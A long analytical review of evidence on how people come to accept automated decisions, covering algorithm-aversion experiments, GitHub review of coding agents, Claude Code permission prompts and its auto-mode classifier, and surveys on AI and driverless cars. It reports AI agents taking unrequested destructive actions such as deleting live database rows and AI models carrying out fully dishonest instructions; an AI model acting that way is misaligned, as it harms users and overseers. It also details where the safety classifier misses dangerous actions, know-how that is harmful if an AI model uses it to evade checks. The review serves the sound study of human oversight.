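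The size of the effect varied considerably. Calculated from the published test statistics, the correlation between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first study and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the three other studies that allow the comparison, which had 354 to 1,036 participants.

Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only six. Those who had seen the model forecast expected about 15, still too many. Their mistake was to judge the model more harshly than a person. They lost confidence in the model when they saw its errors, but seeing a person make larger errors did not consistently lower their confidence in the person.

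Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often preferred algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards it:

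weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move up by 9 pounds on an algorithm's advice and by 6 on other people's. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. It was about the same size when 286 people predicted whether a stranger would find someone attractive. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict that result, and the academics expected the opposite.

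The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model make one also preferred it or were indifferent. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites another explanation, that people trust algorithms more when deciding for others than when deciding for themselves. This fits less well, because participants in both sets of experiments were trying to win money for themselves. Not everyone starts out in favour of algorithms, however. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm. Many were willing to switch to the algorithm when they learned more about it, but many others were not.

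How experience affects trust therefore seems to depend on whether people can see a system's errors, as participants in the 2015 studies could after every practice forecast. This would explain why complaints about credit scoring grew after lenders had to give reasons for refusals. It also means that a long period without objections is weak evidence that people got used to a system, since they may never have minded it much.

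People resist algorithms more when the algorithm would replace their own judgment. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 403 people, 88 per cent chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the algorithm's advice. These results help explain doctors' long resistance to Meehl's formulas. But as the research on complacency in experts shows, people who are reluctant to adopt a machine don't necessarily monitor it well afterwards.

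Giving people a little control can overcome their reluctance to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference to whether they used it. If the same is true at work, an organisation could get staff to accept an automated system by letting them make adjustments too small to matter. In that case, a rule that keeps a person nominally in charge would make delegation easier.

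### Do people accept gradual departures more readily than sudden ones?

The experiment that came closest to testing the claim about small steps can no longer support it. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round.

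Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The group that had seen them rise gradually approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent in the other group, a large difference of 0.86 standard deviations. In a second study with 74 people, the approval rates over two rounds were 43 per cent in the gradual group and 12 per cent in the other.

Some participants may have approved estimates they did not believe, because they had a small financial incentive to do so. A participant earned 4 per cent of any estimate she approved, or 56 cents for $14. There was a one in ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty for a bad approval, so the penalty averaged 50 cents and approving a false $14 estimate was worth about 6 cents. When participants in the second study made their own estimates, the gradual group's average was $11.14, well short of $14. Gino and Bazerman recognised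 the problem and removed the incentive for some participants in a third study.

A more serious problem is that the data may not be reliable. Harvard Business School investigated Francesca Gino's work and concluded that she "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*. The 2009 paper was not among the four, and Gino has denied falsifying data. But Max Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2009 paper and that he had never had the raw data. His account appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers.

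In February 2025, Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it had not confirmed the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. The replication was not fully independent, since he co-wrote the original paper, but he had more reason than most people to hope that it would succeed. One failed replication does not prove that small steps have no effect, but it makes the 2009 figures unfit to cite as evidence of an effect.

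The published statistics also appear to contain an error. In the second study, 74 people judging two estimates each would have made 148 decisions, but the significance test uses 200. Entering the percentages as if they were counts out of 100 gives exactly the reported result. The difference is still significant by the same test once this is corrected, so the error matters less than the missing data.

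The remaining experiments concern people's own dishonesty. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave participants a series of chances to cheat. Participants threw away their worksheets before leaving, unaware that a code on each sheet would let the researchers match it to the answers that participant had claimed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants cheated at twice the rate of the others if their opportunities to cheat began small and then grew. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply.

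Other experiments found the opposite. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports four experiments on whether people work their way up to serious corruption. Participants were more likely to act corruptly when they got the chance all at once than when they had started with minor offences. Later researchers have not always taken these results into account. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change as something that helps people excuse their own behaviour, citing only the study by Welsh and colleagues.

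Even if small steps do make people cheat more, we could infer little from this about human review. Cheats know which rule they are breaking and gain from it, whereas a reviewer who approves a machine's output too quickly may think she is doing her job and usually gets nothing extra for it. She is more like the people who approved estimates of pennies, so the loss of that study leaves a large gap in the evidence. People plausibly judge each change against recent practice, but there is no good experimental evidence that this makes them accept automated decisions they would otherwise have refused.

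### What people will ask a machine to do

Delegation can also change the decision itself. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some made the reports themselves, while others had a machine do it.

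Participants' honesty depended heavily on how they could instruct the machine. Some wrote rules for what it should report after each roll, some trained it by choosing example data, and some set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they used the dial. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie, which probably makes it easier to avoid thinking about the lie.

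The researchers also compared AI models with people acting on someone else's instructions. Those who gave the instructions did not always ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

These results give some support to one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment, the claim that institutions serve people partly because officials can refuse orders. Replacing an official with a compliant machine removes that check even if the person giving the orders keeps full authority. The change appeared the first time people delegated the task, so it does not require habituation. However, the experiments involved small sums and no identifiable victim, and people might write more careful instructions if a court could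 read them later.

### An hour in the laboratory and ten years in an office

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a norm changes. Participants in the first *Algorithm Aversion* study spent about 20 minutes on it, and the pilots in the simulated cockpit flew for two hours in total. By contrast, NASA took about four years to accept O-ring erosion, and the New York Stock Exchange took 30 years to automate most of its trading. A fall in testers' refusals from 17 to 5 per cent within a session does not show that they would fall further over a year. Refusals might rise again after a night's sleep, or after a colleague lost a week's work to a bad command.

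Most participants also decided alone. At NASA, groups of engineers and managers accepted the damage in formal reviews, under pressure from the launch schedule. A laboratory participant has no manager to satisfy, no backlog and no record of what colleagues accepted last year, and can't ask for more staff. If organisations weaken human review mainly through budgets and workload, experiments on individuals will miss most of the process.

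Real responsibility could change the results in either direction. A doctor who might lose her licence has more reason to check a diagnosis than a volunteer who might lose a dollar. But she also has patients waiting, and she may feel safer following a system that her hospital has approved than explaining why she ignored it. Lenders take a similar risk when they override a credit score.

The experiments mostly measured choices and errors. They did not follow participants to see whether they came to think that a person no longer needed to decide, which is the change in norms at issue. A better test would take place inside a large organisation that already planned to automate some decisions. It could expand the system's powers in small steps at some randomly chosen offices and all at once at others, with the system ending up with the same powers at every office. Researchers would plant known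 errors throughout and ask staff each year whether they would regard a missing review as a failing. To detect an effect half as large as the one reported in 2009, they would need about 85 independent units in each group. Reviewers who influenced one another would not count as independent, so the study would need many offices as well as several years.

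## Usage records: how people supervise AI agents over time

Companies that make AI agents and sites where programmers share code have records of people working on real projects with real deadlines. These records cover months of work, far longer than any of the experiments. But nobody planted errors in the agents' work, so the records show how often people approved it and seldom whether they were right to.

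### What a coding agent does and when it asks permission

A coding agent carries out tasks a user describes by reading and changing files, running commands and contacting other computers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four messages, each of which led the agent to take around ten actions. Users made about 70 per cent of decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

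At a permission prompt, the agent pauses, shows the command it is about to run and waits for a yes or no. Under its original settings, Claude Code asked before every command and every file change, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "purposefully conservative". Users could turn the prompts off for certain kinds of commands or altogether.

Approving an agent's actions is different from reviewing its finished code. A programmer can read, test and discard code before anyone uses it, but an action, such as deleting a database, takes effect as soon as it runs. An action may also leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords that the final program never mentions.

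Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code do not always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did.

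Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not heard of one. Heavy users may hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

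### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The best evidence on how review changes with experience comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent submits its finished work there as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A human reviewer then approves it, requests changes or just comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers about seven months in 2025 and 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews, which the researchers sorted into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

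| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history in half, they found a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1 per cent in the first half to 36.8 per cent in the second. Between the two halves, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

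The researchers tested several other explanations. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers were not simply approving easier work. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, although the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time.

The comparison with human-written code is more persuasive. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of people's pull requests for the same projects. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everybody. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of three of them rose by 9 to 10 points each, which suggests that the rise was not due to a single agent improving. But the developers of all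 four main agents in the study updated them during 2025, and parallel improvements would have produced the same pattern.

The study does not measure code quality, so it cannot show whether requests for changes fell because reviewers looked less closely or because agents made fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but lean towards habituation because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also get fewer comments, since reviewers comment mostly when they find something to question. An approval also usually needs less explanation than a request for changes.

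The median time between an agent submitting its work and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably time in a queue, which suggests that reviewers had a growing workload and so a reason to hurry apart from habit. A follow-up study could check for carelessness by tracking the bugs later found in approved changes. If reviewers had become careless while the agents stayed the same, a growing share of approved changes should have needed repair.

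### More automatic approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for those with around 750.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the previous finding doesn't by itself show that oversight declined. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how people supervise. A user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next step, while a user who lets the agent run has to watch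 it and stop it if it goes wrong. In the earlier table of stages, this is the move from approving each case to monitoring.

There is some evidence that this was a sensible response to a better tool. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, employees of the tool's maker are an unusual group, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks succeeded.

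Interruptions are a rough measure of monitoring. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 per cent of cases). In 17 per cent the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the method of oversight.

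The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without intervening. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The long turns are more of a concern. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

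The averages do not show whether the people who stopped approving actions were the same people who interrupted more. The comparison also covers only users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. It is plausible that users switched from approving actions to monitoring them, and some probably did, but the records cannot show whether monitoring caught as many serious errors as approval had.

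### From asking the user to an automated check

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode decides which actions to allow. Reading a file or editing one inside the project needs no approval, since the user can review those edits later. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions such as running commands. It makes a quick decision, then looks more carefully at anything it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with a persuasive one. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

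In Anthropic's tests that spring, the complete check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, though the sample was so small that the true rate could be from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

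Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. It stayed optional at first for large organisations and for people who used Claude through cloud companies. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves, and employers can turn auto mode off for their staff.

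Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

The figure for plans shows that users will refuse a proposal when they think the question is worth answering. It does not prove that they approve commands carelessly, because most commands are routine, while a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another. The planted-command experiment is much better evidence of carelessness.

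In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts and refused 7 per cent. By August, the share refused had fallen to 3 per cent. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have improved. The two figures also may not cover the same people.

Many users had already stopped approving every action. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

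### A safer check or a lapse made official?

The case for the new default depends on comparing auto mode with what users were doing before. Someone who had turned off every prompt gains a check by switching to auto mode. Auto mode also ignores the broadest rules users had written, so the classifier can examine commands that would otherwise have run without review. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Since mid-May, the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions.

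With an automated check, users also have fewer questions to answer, so they may read each one more carefully. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar check that blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. Only about 7 per cent of chats lead to an interruption.

In May and June, Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 per cent.

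These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1 in 100 sessions with manual approval and 3 in 100 in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have done slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

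One objection to the new default is that if a high approval rate is a reason to stop asking, people can lose any right to approve by using it carelessly for long enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue or a deadline. Anthropic could instead have asked fewer and better questions, such as whether the user accepts a plan or an irreversible action. Users often reject plans, which suggests that many would have answered with some care.

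The new default also mainly affects people who had not been bypassing the prompts. People who had never changed the setting moved to auto mode automatically, while those who had chosen another setting might see a single message inviting them to switch. Jeroen Vonk, a technology blogger, had chosen auto mode himself in June and accepted the risk, but he points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Some of those people had been reading every prompt. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this helps only those who know that the default has changed.

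There is less evidence for the October extension. Anthropic said that its testing had led to improvements across its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. Anthropic had warned in its February study that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

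People who decide on such defaults may also have got used to them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that the team had used only auto mode for many months and that going back to prompts was unimaginable, according to *Anthropic вмикає автоматичний режим Клода Кода за замовчуванням* (Сизов, 2026). His remark is as consistent with justified trust as with habituation.

Auto mode is probably safer for a typical user than approving commands by hand, judging mainly by the large gap between them in the planted-command experiment. A careful user working on something important may be worse off with it. The norm of approving every action weakened in practice before anyone changed the rule, because users wrote their own exceptions one at a time for convenience, and no one had to announce the change. That early stage fits the idea of erosion through small steps, but the later change of default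 was an open decision that users could reverse.

### What users notice about their own checking

Approval records cannot show why someone clicked "yes", so researchers have also asked users about their habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, found that the requests were all much alike, and "stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and reading none of what the agent produced. But one person had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

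Most people said their attention depended on the risk. In the survey, 76.6 per cent looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or for greater control of the computer, and 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If they behave as they say, much of the decline in checking is selective and may be reasonable. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21 per cent of developers often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

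Some users know when they are cutting corners. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Several noticed only after something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. People cannot report a lapse they have not noticed, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third.

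People can interact with an agent constantly without checking its work. Interviewees described long exchanges in which they only told the agent that something had not worked and should be fixed, without thinking about the content. In the programming experiment that followed these interviews, people who found and fixed a hidden defect had spent about 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Those who found it may have been reading or thinking during that time. An employer who measured oversight by counting messages and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

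Self-reports seem to be more useful when people compare themselves with their own usual behaviour. In the experiment, programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defects. But of the 16 who found one hidden defect and missed another, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they found it, and only one said the reverse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1 per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. A third said they had become less careful, and their answers probably deserve more weight because they were comparing themselves with their own past.

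## Surveys and staff turnover: the fading memory of human-made decisions

A programmer who has become careless about permission requests can compare her habits with her earlier ones, but a colleague who joins next year, with auto mode already switched on, has no earlier habits to compare. A group can therefore come to accept automated decisions in two ways. Individuals may change their minds, or newcomers may replace those who remember how people used to decide. Habituation happens within individuals, but replacement could end a norm just as completely without anyone's attention or opinion changing.

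### How fast replacement works

Suppose 70 per cent of older adults and 50 per cent of younger adults want a person to make a certain decision. Each year, 2 per cent of adults die and the same number of young people come of age. If everyone keeps their opinion for life, support changes by

0.02 × (50 − 70) = −0.4 percentage points a year

That is 4 points in a decade, and the full 20-point fall takes fifty years.

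Workplaces change much faster. If an office replaces 20 per cent of its staff each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave, about a third of the original staff (0.8⁵) remain after five years and about a ninth after ten. If 70 per cent of the original staff and 50 per cent of new recruits think a person should check each case, support for these checks falls by 4 points in the first year and 13 in five years, compared with 2 points in five years for the country.

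In real offices, new recruits usually leave sooner than long-serving staff, so experience lasts longer than the calculation suggests. But an employer that automates a task may dismiss the people who used to do it, as happened on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and then most of the experience is lost at once. Recruits can also learn the old standard from training or colleagues, so turnover weakens a norm only if nobody passes it on.

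### Pauly and the missing fish

In a short 1995 essay, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts work when stocks are smaller and takes that level as normal, so the whole profession can lose track of the decline. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Scientists had no good way to use such stories, so they left them out.

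Pauly's account differs from the earlier example, in which a company's staff compare each cut in review with last year's practice. In his account, nobody needs to forget anything, because each generation may remember its own starting point accurately.

Pauly's essay offered an idea and a few anecdotes. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 later studies that compared how people of different ages saw the past state of nature. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear difference between older and younger people. In 55 of those 64, older people had the higher baseline: they remembered a richer environment or noticed more decline. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23).

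The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. The count doesn't reflect the size or statistical significance of each difference, and it leaves out 13 mixed results. Including them lowers the share from 86 to 71 per cent. Researchers who looked for the effect among fishers and didn't find it may never have published their results. Older people may also misremember the past as better than it was. All 73 studies surveyed people of different ages at one point in time, so none of them observed a baseline shifting.

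People who lived through a change can lose track of it too. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, distinguish generational amnesia, Pauly's idea, from personal amnesia, in which people come to believe that things were always as they are now. They compared the beliefs of 1,018 people in a rebuilt district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, with local records. The number of fish species in the river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. Contact with nature mostly did not improve residents' understanding of such changes, though those with a real interest in local nature understood them better. By the same reasoning, a clerk with twenty years' service may not remember accurately how carefully her office used to check its cases.

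### Are people getting used to driverless cars?

Surveys about automated driving have run for an unusually long time. The motoring club AAA has asked US drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
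| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2025 | About 60% | 13% |

The early figures come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The later ones come from CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* and the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book. About a quarter of drivers in 2023 said they were unsure. Unless AAA offered that answer in the same way in every survey, the early and late figures are not strictly comparable. The 2025 survey had only 888 respondents, so the rise in trust from 9 per cent the year before is close to what chance could produce.

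These swings are much too fast to be explained by younger adults replacing older ones. In November 2021, 74 per cent of Americans aged 50 and over said they would definitely or probably not want to ride in a driverless vehicle, compared with 52 per cent of younger adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Older Americans more wary than younger adults about prospect of driverless cars*. With that 22-point gap, replacing 2 per cent of adults a year would reduce resistance by less than half a point a year. Fear in the AAA surveys fell 15 points during 2017 and rose 10 points in the next few months because people were changing their minds. Korosec linked the rise to recent crashes, including one in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed someone.

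Over a longer period, there is little sign that Americans have become more willing to ride in driverless cars. In 2014, half of those Pew questioned said they would not ride in a driverless vehicle, according to The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*. By 2021, a majority of both age groups said so. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71 per cent said in February 2026 that they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one. The wording changed between surveys, so small differences mean nothing, but after twelve years of hearing about driverless cars, most people still do not want to ride in one. Britons seem just as reluctant. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73 per cent of Britons were uneasy, a higher share than in any of the other seven countries.

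This tests only the effect of hearing about the cars, because few people have used one. Bishop puts the share of Americans who have taken a ride at 5 per cent. Batur and Pendyala, who surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, put it at about one in fourteen. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of those who had taken a ride said they would be extremely or very comfortable, against 5 per cent of everyone else. An early AAA survey also found that drivers whose own cars had semi-autonomous features were 75 per cent more likely than other drivers to trust the technology. According to Automotive Fleet, AAA believed that gradual experience can ease people's fears. That may be right, but nervous people are also less likely to book a driverless taxi or buy a car with such features. Even if experience explained the whole difference, people could have learned from it that the cars drive well, in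 which case their trust would be justified.

Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, but less comfortable with robotaxis and automated private cars. Their preferences also moved towards cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver keeps watch. This shift could reflect the preference for a middle option that Volokh described, since such cars leave a person nominally in charge.

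### Hiring, medicine and AI in general

Surveys on other decisions show that people care how much of the decision is automated. When Pew asked Americans about hiring in December 2022, 41 per cent opposed letting AI review job applications, but 71 per cent opposed letting it make the final decision. This is fairly direct evidence that the human-authority norm still had wide support. In 2017, 67 per cent had said they were worried about algorithms that could evaluate and hire candidates, but worry is not the same as opposition, so the two surveys do not form a trend. In the 2022 survey, 60 per cent also said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. They could have given that answer because they wanted a person to decide or because they thought the software makes mistakes.

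Pew Research Center has asked a broader question every year since 2021, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, as reported in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
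| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Judging by the 2021 column, replacement should have lowered concern by about a point by 2026, as less worried young people took the place of more worried old people. Instead, concern rose by 15 points. Even if every adult who died had been unconcerned and every new adult were concerned, replacement could have added only about 10 points in five years, so a good part of the rise must come from people who changed their minds. They became more concerned while AI was spreading quickly, whereas habituation predicts that they would become less concerned.

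The views of the youngest adults are particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever they grow up with. In February 2026, 66 per cent of those under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48 per cent of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 35 per cent of the older group, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Some of that gap is because older people were more likely to say they were unsure. Among those who gave a view, the figures are about 52 and 44 per cent.

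None of this shows that young people care more about human authority. Their pessimism may be about work, since 73 per cent of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent in 2024. Someone can fear for her career without minding whether a person approves her loan. Both questions also lead people to think of AI as something new. A borrower who has only known credit scores may never think of credit scoring as a decision that people used to make, and a question about "the increased use of AI" would not reveal that.

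### Age or generation?

The 2021 age gap on driverless cars has two possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. People may become more cautious as they get older, in which case today's 30-year-olds will be wary at 60 and overall resistance will stay about the same. Or people born later may be more at ease with computers throughout their lives, in which case resistance will fade as older people die. One survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because everyone who was 30 in 2021 was also born in about 1991.

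Repeating the survey helps, but it adds a third possibility, that events in a particular year changed everyone's mind. Age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so a steady trend in any one of the three can look like a combination of trends in the other two. Researchers must assume something about one of them before they can estimate the others. The members of each age group also change. Pew's under-30 group in 2026 covered twelve birth years, and people born in five of them had been too young to take part in 2021.

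Surveying the same people every year would at least separate those who changed their minds from those who arrived later. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could do this for anyone who stayed in it, but its published percentages cover the whole sample each time. An employer that surveyed its staff every year could report the answers of long-serving staff and recent recruits separately.

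### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Turnover can remove skill as well as opinions, as Bainbridge warned about the operators of automated plants. There is little direct evidence on whether people who work with AI lose the skill to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly.

That study, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found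 adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics point out that the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a different mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. The study also covered one country for a short period. Three months is a very short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

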